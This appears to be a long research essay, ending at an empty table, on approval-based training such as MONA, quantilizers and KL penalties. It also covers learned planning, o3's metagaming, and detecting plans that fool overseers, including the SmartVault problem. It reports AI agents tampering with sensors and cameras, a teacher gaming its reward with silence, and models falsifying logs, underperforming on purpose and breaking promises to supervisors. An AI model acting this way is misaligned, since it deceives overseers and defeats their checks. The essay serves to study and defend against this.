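One compromise is to let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. Shah recommended this in the discussion of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, and thought it was mostly safe and would prevent many simple errors. It would work less well in the workshop if the agent could move the sensor in a single action, because the overseer would immediately see a cleaner reading.

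### Learning the approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox was exact, which real overseers can't provide. Heath replaced it with a learned approval model, which took one classifier's estimate of the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the chance that it belonged to a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

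This tells us little about whether learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges this and says longer training could either improve performance or bring hacking back. Most settings also had only one run.

Another limitation is that the classifiers must learn from examples that someone has identified as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise hacks.

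### Thinking within a step

Steven Byrnes criticised this kind of training before it was called MONA. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* examines a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Christiano. In this version, an AI thinks in isolation, proposes a real-world step, and thinks again. An auditor rates a small share of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each rating affects only the thinking since the previous step. In the discussion of MONA, Shah confirmed that the two are the same idea.

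Byrnes agrees that the method solves one problem. Without it, an AI might acquire a little money or influence that nobody meant it to have, do better at its task as a result, and receive a reward that makes it more likely to go further next time. If actions are never rewarded for their real consequences, training can't reinforce this behaviour.

Byrnes's doubts begin with how the AI thinks before making a proposal. He assumes that future AIs will learn a model of the world and plan with it, roughly as he believes human brains do, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. If such an AI can think for an hour before each proposal, it will get better ratings by planning ahead, inventing its own strategies, and predicting how the auditor would react to each proposal it might make. The auditor rates only the finished proposal, so a person need not be able to follow the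 thinking behind it. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations to start out clear, become more elaborate, and then turn into manipulation or outright falsehood where the auditor can't check them.

This criticism applies directly to planners. Within each step, Byrnes's AI searches for approval just as the workshop planner does. MONA limits how far into the future the rewards reach, but not how hard the agent searches for a proposal that will score well. If a hard search can exploit the approval model, it can therefore still do so at every step.

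How much damage this does depends on the size of the steps. Byrnes is inclined to accept Karnofsky's view that proposals that look better than they are won't lead to an AI escaping human control. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well short of what could cause unacceptable harm. They admit that this could severely restrict a strongly superhuman agent and that the right step size is uncertain.

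### Short-sighted training and long-term aims

Byrnes argues that a capable planner is likely to come to care about the long term even if it receives only short-term rewards. To predict an auditor's rating, the planner has to predict what the auditor expects to happen, which is related to what will actually happen. The planner's own forecasts will therefore tend to correlate with high ratings, and it may start to value the futures it forecasts as well as the ratings.

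Byrnes accepts that training will correct an AI that gives up a good rating now for something later. But he thinks that under normal conditions the AI's longer-term aims will help it win the next rating, so training will strengthen them. Those aims would conflict with getting a good rating only in a very unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI might succeed at something irreversible before any correction arrived. Better ratings wouldn't solve this, and Byrnes would rather find ways to shape the AI's motives directly.

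Richard Ngo had questioned the approach in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), pointing out that a useful overseer has to judge actions by their likely consequences. If an overseer approves of whatever they expect will lead to more berries, the agent will learn to gather the power and resources that help with collecting berries, much as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Ngo also argued that if the overseer looks at a whole sequence of events before rating the actions in it, a successful manipulation will raise the ratings of every action that contributed. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval later showed a form of this effect.

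Shah, who later helped develop MONA, replied that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward. An overseer who wants berries would object if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get them, whereas a reward that counts berries would not penalise the attempt. This is a good answer when the overseer can recognise such an attempt from the individual steps, but it is weaker when each step looks like a sensible way to get more berries, which was Ngo's concern.

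Ngo and Shah agreed that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe one way this could matter, which they trace largely to discussions like Ngo's. An agent with aims of its own might choose a single action that commits its future self to pursuing them. Training gives it no incentive to do so, but an agent capable enough to do well in training might also think of this. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable worry.

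Experiments show that long-term behaviour can also come from the wider training process. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learners a choice between a higher reward now and conditions that would make the next reward higher. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should take the higher reward now. But when an outer loop repeatedly copied the most successful learners in a group, some gave up immediate reward for better conditions later. The learning rule was still short-sighted, but the outer loop selected for results over many steps. Some learners did the same without an outer loop. Moving learners between environments could prevent this, because a learner then didn't benefit from the conditions it had created.

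The same thing could happen with MONA. If developers trained twenty agents and kept the one whose projects turned out best, they would be selecting for long-term results, including any that came from a hack. To keep MONA's protection, they would have to choose among agents without relying on outcomes that the agents could corrupt.

### The cost in capability

Byrnes is more confident in a different complaint, that AIs trained this way may be unable to do anything important. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. Seeing that the proposal is reasonable isn't enough, because the AI doesn't care whether the aeroplane gets built. The auditor has to rate the one proposal that helps above perhaps a million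 that only sound helpful. Byrnes thinks this could require the auditor to redo much of the project.

It is especially hard to reward an AI for finding things out. An AI might propose buying a $225 laser-safety standard because it isn't sure what the rules are, but the auditor can't tell whether it already knows them. The AI can therefore learn from the ratings to propose purchases that look informative, even if they wouldn't resolve its own uncertainty.

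Ngo made the related point that a myopic trainer has to judge each action straight away, before seeing how it turns out. An ordinary trainer, by contrast, can wait for the reply to an agent's email before deciding whether the email was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can make some good strategies harder to teach. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. The researchers consider this drawback acceptable for strongly superhuman systems, because a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting an error in the reward. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring was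 the better remedy.

The MONA paper doesn't answer Byrnes point by point, but some of its results bear on his complaint. It proves that if the approval for each action is the future reward an expert would get after it, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's next action even if the expert would carry on as usual afterwards. In the test-writing task, a two-step programming exercise, the agent still improved when the approval ignored whether the tests covered the problem. These results show that the overseer doesn't have to be perfect. But the task requires almost none of the background knowledge that Byrnes's auditor lacks, and the proof assumes that someone can estimate the expert's future reward accurately.

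A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether an agent trained to use a computer would just learn actions that look good to its judges and achieve nothing. Shah thought this was unlikely for an agent of modest ability. If an overseer wrongly approves of clicking on "Menu" while the agent is booking a restaurant table, they can approve of going back at the next step, and probably won't make the same mistake twice in a row. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still book the table.

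The argument works for a restaurant booking because mistakes soon become obvious, but in the aeroplane project an overseer might approve of useless steps for months. Another commenter suggested having AI debaters argue over which of two possible next steps is better until they convince a human rater, who would prefer understandable steps. The commenter conceded that a sufficiently intelligent AI or a long enough record might completely confuse the rater, but thought people would still be easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step.

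## Designs with limited search or none

MONA limits how far ahead an agent's rewards reach, but the agent can still search hard within each step. Developers could instead weaken the search or leave it out, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a reason to consider this. It calls a flawed reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. If the agent may adopt any policy, only trivial rewards pass this test. Designers therefore have to restrict the policies, limit the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards.

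### Imitating people

An imitator learns how likely a person is to take each action in each situation, and acts with the same probabilities. It doesn't rate its options, so there is no score to exploit. In the workshop, the approval model's mistaken 9 for plan B, the odd sequence of fan and door movements, would not affect an imitator. People practically never carry out that sequence, so a good imitator wouldn't either.

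*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true value into a score the agent can see and a part it can't. If the agent knows only that the hidden part isn't too bad on average when people act, imitating them exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee, and every other strategy could turn out arbitrarily badly.

An imitator cannot do much better than the people it copies, and it also copies their faults. If people leave bad dust readings out of 5% of their reports, as in plan C, the imitator will too. The overseer's mistakes and people's tampering with evidence therefore remain, but at their ordinary rate.

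### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a compromise between imitation and maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks the actions people might take by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely people are to take each. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

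Let D(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities in that fraction add up to 1. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, which is at most D(a)/q, and lower-ranked actions get none. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

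quantilizer's expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × c(a) / q = ordinary expected cost / q

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected damage is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour does an average of 0.02 points of hidden damage per job, the quantilizer does at most 2 points on average. It therefore does better overall if its actions score at least 2 points higher than ordinary ones.

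The bound doesn't depend on how many plans the agent considers. In the earlier example with one exploit in 1,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average a true value of about 1.1 even if it considered a million plans. Taking the best of only 1,000 plans averaged −5.5.

The workshop example shows where the protection is weak. Suppose people replace the filter in 50% of cases, send an incomplete report in 5%, move the sensor in 0.1%, and in the rest do a modest clean-up whose score and true value are both 4. The other scores and values are unchanged.

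| Method | Replaces filter (A) | Incomplete report (C) | Moves sensor (D) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 5.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 89.8% | 10% | 0.2% | 6.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 4.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Highest score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A mild quantilizer does best. Plan B never appears and plan D stays fairly rare, because people seldom do either. Plan C soon becomes the usual choice, because it is common and the overseer overrates it. Quantilizers therefore protect well against errors about unusual behaviour, which probably include most of the approval model's mispredictions, but poorly against the overseer's own mistakes about ordinary behaviour.

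A quantilizer also has no guarantee at all, Carey shows, if actions can have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. People's rare triumphs may then make up for their rare disasters, and a quantilizer could select the disasters without the triumphs. If there is a limit to how much hidden harm any single action can do, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

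MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty with repeated decisions is that the factor 1/q can apply at every step, so over ten steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Choosing once among complete policies keeps the factor at 10, but developers then need to know how likely people are to follow each policy.

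Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with a misleading score, training each one to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three games. For example, one agent was rewarded for leaning forward and leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers always got better true results than the reinforcement learning agents, but they rarely beat plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than the imitator at hopping. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

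### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

RLHF limits optimisation more loosely, by penalising Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. A policy that always takes an action the reference policy takes with probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p), measured in nats. In the workshop, always moving the sensor would give a divergence of 6.9 nats, and always sending the incomplete report only 3.0. Like a quantilizer, the penalty does least to prevent plans like C.

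*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness. The reference policy is usually a learned imitation of people, and an agent can stay close to the imitation while acting very differently from the people. Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the evidence doesn't rule it out. An agent that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the people.

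They prove that an ideal imitator has this problem in any situation that is new to it. Such an imitator considers every possible account of how people behave and gives simpler accounts more weight. For each account, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and then predicts that people maximise reward. Both fit all past data equally well, and the second is only slightly more complicated, so the imitator must give it non-negligible weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then start maximising reward. Its divergence from the imitator, measured in nats, depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data hardly helps, because events that are simple to describe keep happening for the first time.

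Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's KL divergence from that policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral also predicts more silence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the silences were at least as frequent.

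GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the trained agent's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. The experiment supports the claim that simple, inhuman behaviour needs only a small budget. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, because current systems were too weak to do that.

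One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible account of people's behaviour gives it, and asks for help when the probabilities don't add up to 1. With high probability, requiring the agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the people themselves. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

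Other researchers have changed what the penalty measures or tried to do without it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often the agent and the reference policy visit each situation, instead of comparing their actions, and reports that this can prevent reward hacking while still raising the true reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found the divergence penalty unnecessary when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic. Pessimism mainly addresses errors in predicting the overseer's judgments, since the model is still trained to predict those judgments even when they are mistaken.

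### Training is a search too

The silent teacher was an ordinary model-free policy that didn't compare plans when it acted. It had learned to exploit the reward during training, where the search took place: many ways of talking to the student were tried, and those that scored well were strengthened. The same is true of a chatbot trained by RLHF. If training comes across behaviour that benefits from the three gaps, it can therefore build all of them into a policy before anyone uses it.

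Removing the planner still has the advantage that developers can test the finished policy before they release it, because the search ends when training ends instead of starting again at every decision. But the policy can't work out a new plan for a situation that its learned behavior doesn't cover.

This advantage depends on the policy really consisting of habits, and training might also produce a policy that plans.

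### Networks that learn to plan

Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied how the network chooses moves without that search. They altered its internal activity one square at a time and found that in certain positions its choice depended unusually heavily on squares involved in later moves. They also found components that carry information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. A probe, a small model trained to read the network's activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with one clearly best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer sequences and found signs that the network also considers alternative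 moves.

This network trained on games played with search, so it may have learned to imitate a planner. A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, is better evidence because it learned by model-free reinforcement learning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that the network stores a planned route for each box in its internal activity and extends the route square by square. Developers who chose model-free training to avoid a planner would still have got one in this case.

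The planning was shallow, though. The network failed a level of 40 by 40 squares, where its plan couldn't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares and faded before it reached the target.

The best-known example in language models involves planning rhymes. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyming words before it starts the line that will end with one. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line ending in another rhyme. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also mentions evidence of looking ahead in simple block-stacking problems, but notes that such studies examine particular mechanisms and don't reveal a complete algorithm.

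All these networks plan towards a chess move, a box's target or a rhyme. None of the experiments shows a network comparing actions by how much an overseer would approve of them. But they show that not finding a planner in a program's code is weak evidence that the trained system doesn't plan.

### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so they can search openly in that text. A model can list several options, guess how each would be graded, and use those guesses to choose one. It then does much the same thing as the workshop planner, although nobody programmed it to search this way.

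Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, measured how often this kind of thinking appears. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training. As training went on, metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because on one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

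Later safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late training version with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

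The large drop on the log test could mean that the model had learned to act well for good reasons, or only that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

A model's written reasoning can leave out thoughts that affect its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

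### Does it change what models do?

A model might think about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how an AI behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

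Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion, so it may have already assumed that completion was rewarded.

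The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless preferences about coding style, where neither choice was better. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between users, leadership and the law changed little. Training a model to cheat on software tests had a similar effect. It raised one open model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the documents never mentioned the cheats it had learned.

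This is close to the experiment that would distinguish a sycophantic habit from a prediction of the rater's approval. A fixed habit of breaking promises, or of writing code in a certain style, wouldn't reverse when the model learned something new about its grader. The late version of o3 must have used its belief about the grader to choose what to do.

The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. Comparisons between early and late versions are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because any bias in the documents affects both versions.

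Other evidence suggests that beliefs about evaluation affect behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common.

### The case that most of it is habit

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) that people conflate reflexes with flexible reward-pursuit. A *reflex* is a behavior that training rewarded so consistently that the model now does it everywhere. *Flexible reward-pursuit* adapts when the model learns something new about what will earn reward. Claude Fable 5 has verbal habits that probably once pleased an automated judge. When a user convinces the model that these habits annoy them, it can accurately explain why they are annoying, but it keeps using them. A model trying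 to please that user, or to make a judge think the user was pleased, would stop.

Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing Højmark and colleagues, but claims that they do this mainly in situations that look graded, such as benchmark problems, and that they can usually tell these from a real person's work. In everyday programming, nostalgebraist finds that the newest models do the task and don't try to cheat.

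One of the metagaming researchers replied that other users do regularly see reward hacking in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist found this plausible and consistent with the argument, since some ordinary tasks look more like graded ones than others. So the two sides disagree less about whether models pursue approval than about how often real use triggers this. That isn't very reassuring for an overseer, because a request for work that will be inspected and scored looks a lot like a graded task.

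A model can also think about a grader without aiming at its approval, just as a person may wonder what an examiner wants because the question is ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of their post, a contributor observes that models often talk themselves into believing that a bad action is what the developers really wanted. Such a model is at least partly trying to do what its developers want, though it may act the same way as one that aims only for a high grade.

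### What one would have to measure

A system does no search in the relevant sense if nothing selects its behaviour by comparing the predicted approval of different options. Inspecting the program can rule out only a planner that developers wrote.

To find out whether training selected for errors in the approval model, developers would have to track both that model's score and an independent judgement of true value during training, without using the judgement to train the policy or the approval model. If the score keeps rising while the judged value falls, training has built those errors into the policy.

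The finished system needs a different test. Changing only its beliefs about what the overseer rewards isn't enough, because it may infer that users want the same thing. Researchers could instead train two copies, as Højmark and colleagues did. One would learn that the overseer rewards one kind of behaviour and users want the opposite, and the other would learn the reverse. If predicted approval doesn't guide the system, neither copy's behaviour should shift towards what it was taught the overseer rewards. Researchers would have to run the test on the kind of work the system will be given, since a model can act from habit in conversation but pursue a grade when it writes code.

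Sensitivity to the overseer's preferences shows that a system uses predicted approval, but not how hard it searches. Researchers could measure search by adding a new flaw to the overseer's rating, one that no behaviour rewarded in training would exploit, and giving the system increasing amounts of time to think before it acts. A system acting from habit should exploit the flaw about equally often however long it thinks. If it exploits the flaw more often when it thinks for longer, it is searching, and a plot of exploitation against thinking time shows how much deliberation is safe. Shallow planners like the Sokoban network might show no increase on a short task and a small increase on a long one.

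A null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall an implanted belief when asked directly but still fail to recall it during a complicated task. Researchers would first have to show that the system had the new belief available when it made its choice.

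## Detecting plans that win approval without being good

A system that chooses plans by predicted approval may still choose good ones, so developers also have to check the plans themselves. They can't rely on the score, because a good plan and an exploit can score equally high. The right check depends on what went wrong. The approval model may have mispredicted the overseer, the overseer may be mistaken, or the plan may have influenced the overseer or the evidence.

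### Fresh ratings of the plans the search favours

Developers can check whether the approval model mispredicts the overseer by asking the overseer to rate plans that the search ranks highly and comparing those ratings with the predictions. The overseer should work under the same conditions as for the training ratings, so that extra time or information can't explain a difference. Mixing in ordinary plans without saying which are which also helps. In the workshop, plan B would get a 2 instead of the predicted 9.

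An overseer can find exploits with far fewer ratings by rating the search's winners instead of random plans. In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 is an exploit, rating 100 random plans gives the overseer a 10% chance of seeing an exploit, while rating the winners of five searches, each over 1,000 plans, gives about a 99% chance.

The overseer's actual rating is normally somewhat below the prediction, because the optimizer's curse inflates the top predicted score even when searching helps. The warning sign is an actual rating that falls as the search gets longer. Developers can check for this by running searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 plans and having the overseer rate each winner. Tian and colleagues run a similar test on world models by executing the plan after every round of search, and suggest starting with about 50 problems. The easier checks they tried were unreliable because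 the search had found plans whose predicted endings looked ordinary.

The overseer should also rate a few plans that the search rejected. When a planner fails, its search may not have found a good plan, or its scorer may have ranked a good plan too low. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner with a small search had a successful plan among its final candidates in 90.3% of episodes on a maze task, but its top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2%, so the scorer often ranked a failing plan above a successful one. On another task, a larger search with the same scorer raised success from 12.5% to 67.4%.

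The result of a check depends on the starting states as well as the plans. Bakshi and Bose found that hard search usually took their robots to states where the scorer ranked plans less accurately than it did along the cloned policy's path. HalfCheetah was the only exception among the settings where search exploited the scorer. A check that starts only from ordinary states would therefore make most of these scorers look better than they are.

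### Labellers who share the model's mistakes

Fresh ratings often come from the same people who supplied the training ratings. If a labeller overrates reports that begin with good news, the approval model learns to overrate them too. When the developers ask that labeller to check the plans the model scores highest, the labeller makes the same mistake again, and the model appears accurate.

Bakshi and Bose work out when this makes a check misleading. Let the model's score be the true value plus an error e, and the evaluator's judgement be the true value plus an error u, with neither error related to the true value. The check then measures a correlation of

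(σ_v² + covariance of e and u) / (σ_r × √(σ_v² + σ_u²))

where σ_v, σ_r and σ_u are the standard deviations of the true values, the scores and the evaluator's errors. What the developers want to know is the correlation between score and true value, which is σ_v / σ_r. If the true values and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, the right answer is 0.71. With bell curves throughout, the check gives these results:

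| Correlation between the two errors | Correlation the check measures | Pairs the model and evaluator order the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

If the evaluator's errors are independent of the model's, the model looks worse than it is, which leads only to excessive caution, but a flawed model looks perfect to an evaluator who makes all the same mistakes.

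With 100 pairs, chance error is considerable, since 75% agreement is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.87. Ranking more pairs reduces this error but doesn't remove a shared mistake. To do that, developers need an evaluator who learned to judge plans in a different way, or evidence that the labeller didn't have.

### Quick ratings and better-informed ones

If the approval model predicts the overseer correctly and the overseer is wrong, new ratings from the same overseer won't reveal the error. The overseer will give Plan C the predicted 8 every time they rate the incomplete report. Developers have to compare the ordinary quick rating with a better one from someone who has more time, sees evidence that the plan left out, or waits for the result.

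More time alone may not be enough. The dust readings are missing from the report, so studying it for longer won't reveal them, but a few minutes with the sensor's log would lower plan C's rating to 2.

Waiting for the result can reveal much that an immediate rating misses, as it did with the two shopping chatbots whose immediate ratings were nearly the same. In plan D, though, the agent has corrupted the result. A later rating should therefore rely on evidence the agent couldn't tamper with, such as a reading from a second dust meter that the overseer brings.

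Careful raters may also just be harsher, so developers can have them rate ordinary plans too. Suppose careful rating lowers ordinary plans from 6 to 5.5 and the search's plans from 8 to 4. Harshness probably accounts for half a point of the second drop. The other 3.5 points suggest that the search is finding plans that look better than they are.

### Changing what the overseer can see

To test for influence, developers can keep the facts the same and change what the overseer will see or believe. In the workshop, they could tell the planner that the overseer will also check the air with a hand-held meter. The dust and tools are the same, so an agent that aims at clean air has no reason to change its plan. If the approval model takes the meter into account, the planner drops plan D, because moving the sensor no longer scores a 9.

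Developers can also change the facts while keeping the readings the same. Suppose the planner learns that the sensor has jammed and always shows clean air. A planner that aims at clean air would still replace the filter, and might report the fault, while one that aims at the rating could do nothing and get the same rating.

Researchers can change a trained model's beliefs about whoever judges it, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) provide a small case in which the right result is known. They trained a language model to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the model received more reward for accepting a wrong answer when the evaluator was more suggestible. After training, the model accepted more wrong answers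 when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator, though the arithmetic was no harder. Models trained without the descriptions, or with shuffled ones, hardly responded to them.

Those other models were still very sycophantic, so a model can pass this test while behaving badly out of habit. A change of plan also doesn't always mean manipulation, since a good assistant explains more to an overseer who knows less. The change is worrying if the plan gets worse when the overseer can see less, and someone has to judge independently whether it has.

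### The SmartVault problem

All these tests need somebody who can find out what a plan really did. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when only the AI knows. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and a large number of machines too complicated for a person to operate. An AI runs the machines as follows:

1. A predictor takes recent camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
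2. People look at forecasts and judge whether the diamond seems safe.
3. A second model learns to predict those judgements.
4. A search tries many sequences of actions and executes the one whose forecast has the best predicted judgement.

This is the same kind of planner as the one in the workshop, since the predictor is a world model and the second model is an approval model. Some of the action sequences it finds stop a thief. Others let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecasts for both kinds look equally good, and people can't follow the actions well enough to tell them apart.

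More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough search might defeat them all. They also think something has gone wrong if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, considers a worst case in which the tampering disconnects the camera and the machines from the world and connects them to a convincing simulation, so no later inspection through them would reveal anything.

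The predictor has the missing information in some form, because it couldn't forecast the images from a hacked camera without representing the hack. The proposal is therefore to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

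### The direct translator and the human simulator

Developers could train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the images and the actions.

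| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer in human training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that people can see | No | No | No |
| Theft that people can't detect | No | Yes | Yes, if included |

If the developers leave out the undetectable thefts, both reporters get a perfect score. If they include some by mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

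Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for training data that would distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that answers as a human observer would. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another who is watching, then supply the true answers. Suppose the operator exploits software flaw 9, while the observer thinks of checking only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100 flaws that people could think of, gives right ones. The second reporter would still miss tampering that no person could think of.

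AI assistants could help people think of more than they could alone. This isn't enough if the predictor has learned things that the assistants can't discover and explain with a similar amount of computing. Favouring the simpler reporter may not work either. The human picture of the world could be much simpler than the predictor's, so simulating the human picture could be easier than translating the predictor's.

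A commenter on the announcement of ARC's prize suggested making the predictor use human concepts from the start. Someone replied that this might make its predictions worse, and that others would then build a better predictor without the constraint. The approach might still work in practice if the loss of accuracy were small and developers agreed to accept it.

### What the prize round settled

The center offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and gave 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample published so far. The center then described a way in which each main type of proposal could still fail. These are five of the ideas:

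| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
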